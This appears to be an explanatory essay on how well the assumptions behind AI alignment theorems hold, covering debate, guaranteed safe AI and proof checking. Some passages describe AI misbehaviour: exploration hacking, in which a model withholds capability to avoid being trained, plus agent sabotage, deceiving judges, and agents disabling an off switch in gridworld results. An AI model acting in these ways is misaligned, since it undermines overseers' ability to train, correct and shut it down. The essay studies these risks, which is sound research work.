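| Debaters near equilibrium are mostly correct | Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | Proof |
| | Examining every argument would find the truth | Theoretical arguments |
| | Human judges make few systematic errors | Experiments with trial debates |
| | The model that simulates the judges is accurate | Experiments on its ability to deceive |
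| | Small errors don't change the answer (stability) | None |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training corrects any drift | Informal argument and checks of the set-up |
| A few errors can't cause serious harm | Sabotage takes many bad actions | Expert analysis of possible attacks |
| | The agent can't take that many | Calculation from the error rate |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since published proofs about the protocol, with a corrected definition of stability. The largest gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids strategies that would earn high reward so that training won't reinforce them. One suggested test is to keep Alice fixed, train Bob further, and see whether Alice's reward falls. A plateau in training doesn't rule out exploration hacking, since the Gemini critic still had unused ability after its win rate levelled off.

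The final calculation also depends on whether errors are independent. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 percent and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in ten million. But the average rate would be the same if one run in a hundred contained 100 bad actions and the rest contained none. Developers therefore need evidence that errors are rare and that they don't cluster.

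The debate sketch concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally for justifying systems after developers have built them. In older safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism only partly applies to the debate sketch, because researchers can use its gaps to decide what to work on before anyone relies on the kind of agent it describes.

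Developers can make some assumptions true by design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose an AI that only estimates how likely statements are to be true, and whose training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. They prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, assuming, among other things, that random initialization would rarely produce one. Developers choose the training signal, so they can check the assumption about rewards. The assumption about initialization rests on the argument that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. This is a counting argument, and counting possible functions gave a badly wrong prediction of how networks generalize, so the argument needs evidence from real training. The paper also lists what the theorem does not cover, including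 misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data.

Lists like these make it possible to compare alignment approaches. One proposal from an online discussion is to make a table with a row for each approach and a column for each assumption, and to rank the approaches by how credible their assumptions are. Debate would have marks under near-equilibrium play and reliable judges, and the Bayesian guardrail would have one under realizability. Counting the marks would be misleading, since one implausible assumption can outweigh several safe ones. Researchers make progress when they replace a doubtful assumption with a more credible one.

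### How confidence combines

Suppose a theorem has five assumptions and a developer is 90 percent confident in each. The chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 10 = 50 percent, so the theorem guarantees only 50 percent confidence in its conclusion. If the assumptions are independent, the figure is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. If they are all true or all false together, it is 90 percent. In general,

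P(conclusion) ≥ 1 − the sum of the probabilities that each assumption is false

If ten assumptions are each 90 percent likely to hold, the probability that they all hold could be as low as zero. To guarantee at least a 90 percent probability that five equally likely assumptions all hold, each has to be at least 98 percent likely.

A theorem's conclusion may be more likely than its assumptions are to all hold, because it can be true even if an assumption is false. But calculating the probability that the assumptions hold is no use when one of them is an idealization taken literally. For example, the probability that a language model acts perfectly optimally is zero. Developers have to estimate how likely the model is to be close enough to optimal for the conclusion to hold, and without an error bound they can only use their judgement.

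A theorem helps most when its assumptions are more credible than its conclusion was beforehand. A proof that some system is safe if P ≠ NP would be very reassuring, because nearly all complexity theorists believe this, though nobody has proved it. If tests have already made developers 95 percent confident that a system is safe, a theorem whose assumptions have a 59 percent chance of all being true adds little.

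A theorem can also reduce confidence in its assumptions. If someone thinks the assumptions have a 59 percent chance of all being true but gives the conclusion only a 20 percent chance, the proof shows that these numbers are inconsistent, but not which one to change.

### Testing an assumption or a prediction

Researchers tested an assumption of the theorem about the KL penalty by measuring the tails of reward models. A separate experiment tested a prediction by training a model on heavy-tailed rewards, and the model's quality collapsed. Developers can often test an assumption earlier and more safely than a prediction, since they can examine a reward model before they train an agent that might exploit it.

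A failed prediction shows that at least one assumption is false for that system, or that the experiment didn't measure what it was meant to. It doesn't show which assumptions, if any, are false. If five independent assumptions each have a 90 percent probability of being true, learning only that at least one is false lowers the probability of each to about 76 percent.

A failure of this kind occurred in the test on molecules, where the students' errors exceeded the simple bound from the theorem about students that outperform their teachers. The theorem is still correct, so some assumption must not have held. Perhaps the student's class of functions didn't contain the true function, or the student had too few examples to find the best function in its class. Training the student on plenty of correct answers would help distinguish these explanations. If it still made large errors, its class probably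 didn't contain the true function.

A successful prediction may support the wrong explanation. For example, the 2017 gridworld results fit the idea that on-policy learning makes agents disable an off switch. Testing Virtual Sarsa, which is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, could have shown that this idea was wrong.

### One conclusion from several models

When researchers can't remove an idealization, they can check whether their conclusion depends on it by deriving the same conclusion from models with different idealizations, a method called robustness analysis. The ecologist Richard Levins argued for this method in 1966, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among false models need not be evidence of anything.

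The philosopher Michael Weisberg gave a partial answer in 2006. He proposed that when several models share a result, researchers should identify the common structure that produces it and check whether the real system has that structure. For example, many models of predators and prey imply that a poison that harms both species will increase the prey's share of the total population. The models differ in their details, but in all of them predators need prey in order to multiply, and more prey die when predators are common. Ecologists can look for those relationships in a real population.

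The power-seeking theorems pass part of this test. Most goals favour keeping options open whether the agent is optimal or merely retargetable, and Tarsney's version replaces the MDP with a decision tree. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on perfect optimality or on the Markov assumption. But all these theorems treat possible goals or outcomes symmetrically, so they could all mislead in the same way if training strongly favours some goals. In that case, another theorem with the same symmetry would add little evidence. Thornley's theorem about off buttons is a more useful check because it doesn't count goals.

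One theorem can show that another's result holds without its assumptions only if both reach the same conclusion, and it is easy to get this wrong when they use the same words. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) discusses whether a capable agent must contain a model of its environment. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's Good Regulator Theorem of 1970 seems to imply that it must, but the "model" can be trivial, since an agent can succeed on a simple task by always taking the same action. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent that does well enough on a rich set of goals must contain a good estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. Their proof assumes deterministic policies and full observation. The Good Regulator Theorem doesn't show that their result holds without those assumptions, because it concerns a much weaker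 kind of model.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed guaranteed safe AI, a family of approaches that make the assumptions part of the system. In these approaches, a world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI's output meets the specification according to the world model. The AI affects the world only through outputs that pass this check.

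The main objection is that no proof can show that the world model is right. Engineers used formal verification on the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Their proof ruled out certain design errors but didn't cover the atmosphere, the parachute or a broken transistor. Modelling how a new virus affects a human body, or how a message affects voters, would be far harder. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) adds that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe to use, because errors in memory or in the evaluation of plans can still lead to unsafe decisions.

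*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can leave some facts open, as infra-Bayesian hypotheses do, provided that it includes everything that could really happen. Suppose a proof shows that a drone will stay inside a fence in any wind below 60 kilometres an hour. The engineers then need to be right about that limit, but they don't have to predict the wind. If a monitor makes the drone land when the wind reaches 40, the proof depends on the wind not rising from 40 to 60 before the drone is down, which engineers can check against weather records.

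Another reply is that the verifier only needs to look a couple of steps ahead if a simple backup controller is known to be safe. It then only has to show that the backup could still take over after those steps. The post also argues that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit so people can inspect them.

These replies work well for drones, where physics supplies usable limits. A commenter on the post asked how anyone could produce such a model of human psychology. A model in which a person might do anything after reading a message would be true, but no verifier could use it to prove that a message is safe. The post suggests limiting hidden influence by asking the AI only for solutions that are provably unique. The AI can then only give the solution or decline, so its choice conveys at most one bit. That would block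 most manipulation, but few requests to language models have a unique correct answer.

A critic on the same page calls the agenda "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic, citing methods that learn world models with measurable error. Developers would still need to know whether the measured error also applies in situations the agent hasn't encountered.

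Dalrymple's programme has moved from the control of physical systems to general tools for mathematical assurance, including the verification of software and hardware, according to ARIA (2025), the British research agency that funds it. On its page *Safeguarded AI*, the agency attributes the change to rapid progress in frontier AI and says it plans to apply the tools to cybersecurity. Proofs are better suited to software because engineers can describe a program's instructions far more exactly than they can describe a person.

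### What a proof checker confirms

In 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs that settled major open problems in mathematics. A proof checker confirms that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) points out that the checker can't determine whether a formal model matches the real program, or whether the specification captures what people want.

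*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that translate mathematics into formal language, includes an example in which a system received the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45. The system's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement can be proved even though the original is false.

Unfaithful translations are more common when the original argument is wrong. Experts who checked the system in *LeanSide* (2026) found them for 18 of 1,038 correct steps in students' proofs, but for 22 of 117 incorrect steps. Sometimes the system had silently corrected the student's mistake because the formal version wouldn't compile otherwise.

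An alignment theorem can be vacuously true because nothing satisfies all its assumptions. In many repeated games, for instance, no class of strategies meets all four of Nachbar's conditions. A theorem that assumed all four would be true of those games whatever it concluded, and a proof checker would accept it. Researchers can guard against this by constructing an example that meets all the assumptions, as Wyeth and colleagues did with reflective oracles.

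A better choice of what to model can narrow the gap between a proof and a system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Because the proofs are about compiled code, they don't rely on an AI's interpretation of the source. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026) reports that the proofs rule out memory errors only for inputs of up to 64 megabytes, on one type of processor.

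As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work is in choosing what to prove and checking that it fits the system. Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that engineers used to ask how to prove a property and now ask which properties they can prove. For a language model, proving that the code multiplies matrices correctly is much easier than formally defining an honest answer.

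### Are theorems with imperfect assumptions worth pursuing?

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, argues that testing can find failures but can't show that an important class of failures is absent. It calls for precise definitions and guarantees under explicit assumptions, as in cryptography. Supporters of this kind of work would prove a theorem under strong assumptions, compare it with experiments, and then weaken the assumptions, so they don't expect the first theorems to describe reality well. Computer scientists already analyse algorithms on idealized machines, and much of what they prove carries over to real ones. Similarly, a proof that a system would accept correction in a world that obeyed Newton's laws could be good evidence about our world, where those laws are only approximately true.

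Sceptics reply that an overlooked deviation from a theorem's assumptions can reverse its result. For example, in the game where Bob pays Alice x times y, infinitely small training steps would keep the players circling the equilibrium at a constant distance, but actual training moved them away from it. A correct proof for infinitely small steps could therefore still be misleading about actual training. Many sceptics would rather work on ways to fail safely, learn from the failure and try again. Some add that in a race between companies, teams that wait for proofs will lose to teams that build what users want.

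The two sides disagree partly about how many attempts developers will get. If mistakes are recoverable, developers can find false assumptions by experiment, and theory mainly helps them choose what to test. If the first serious mistake could be irreversible, a guarantee matters much more, but its assumptions about the system are also harder to test in advance. In that case, the most useful theorems rest on assumptions that developers can check or enforce before deployment, such as which actions a filter allows or which signals enter training. Theorems that depend on the goals a network has learned are much harder to use, because nobody can yet read those goals reliably.
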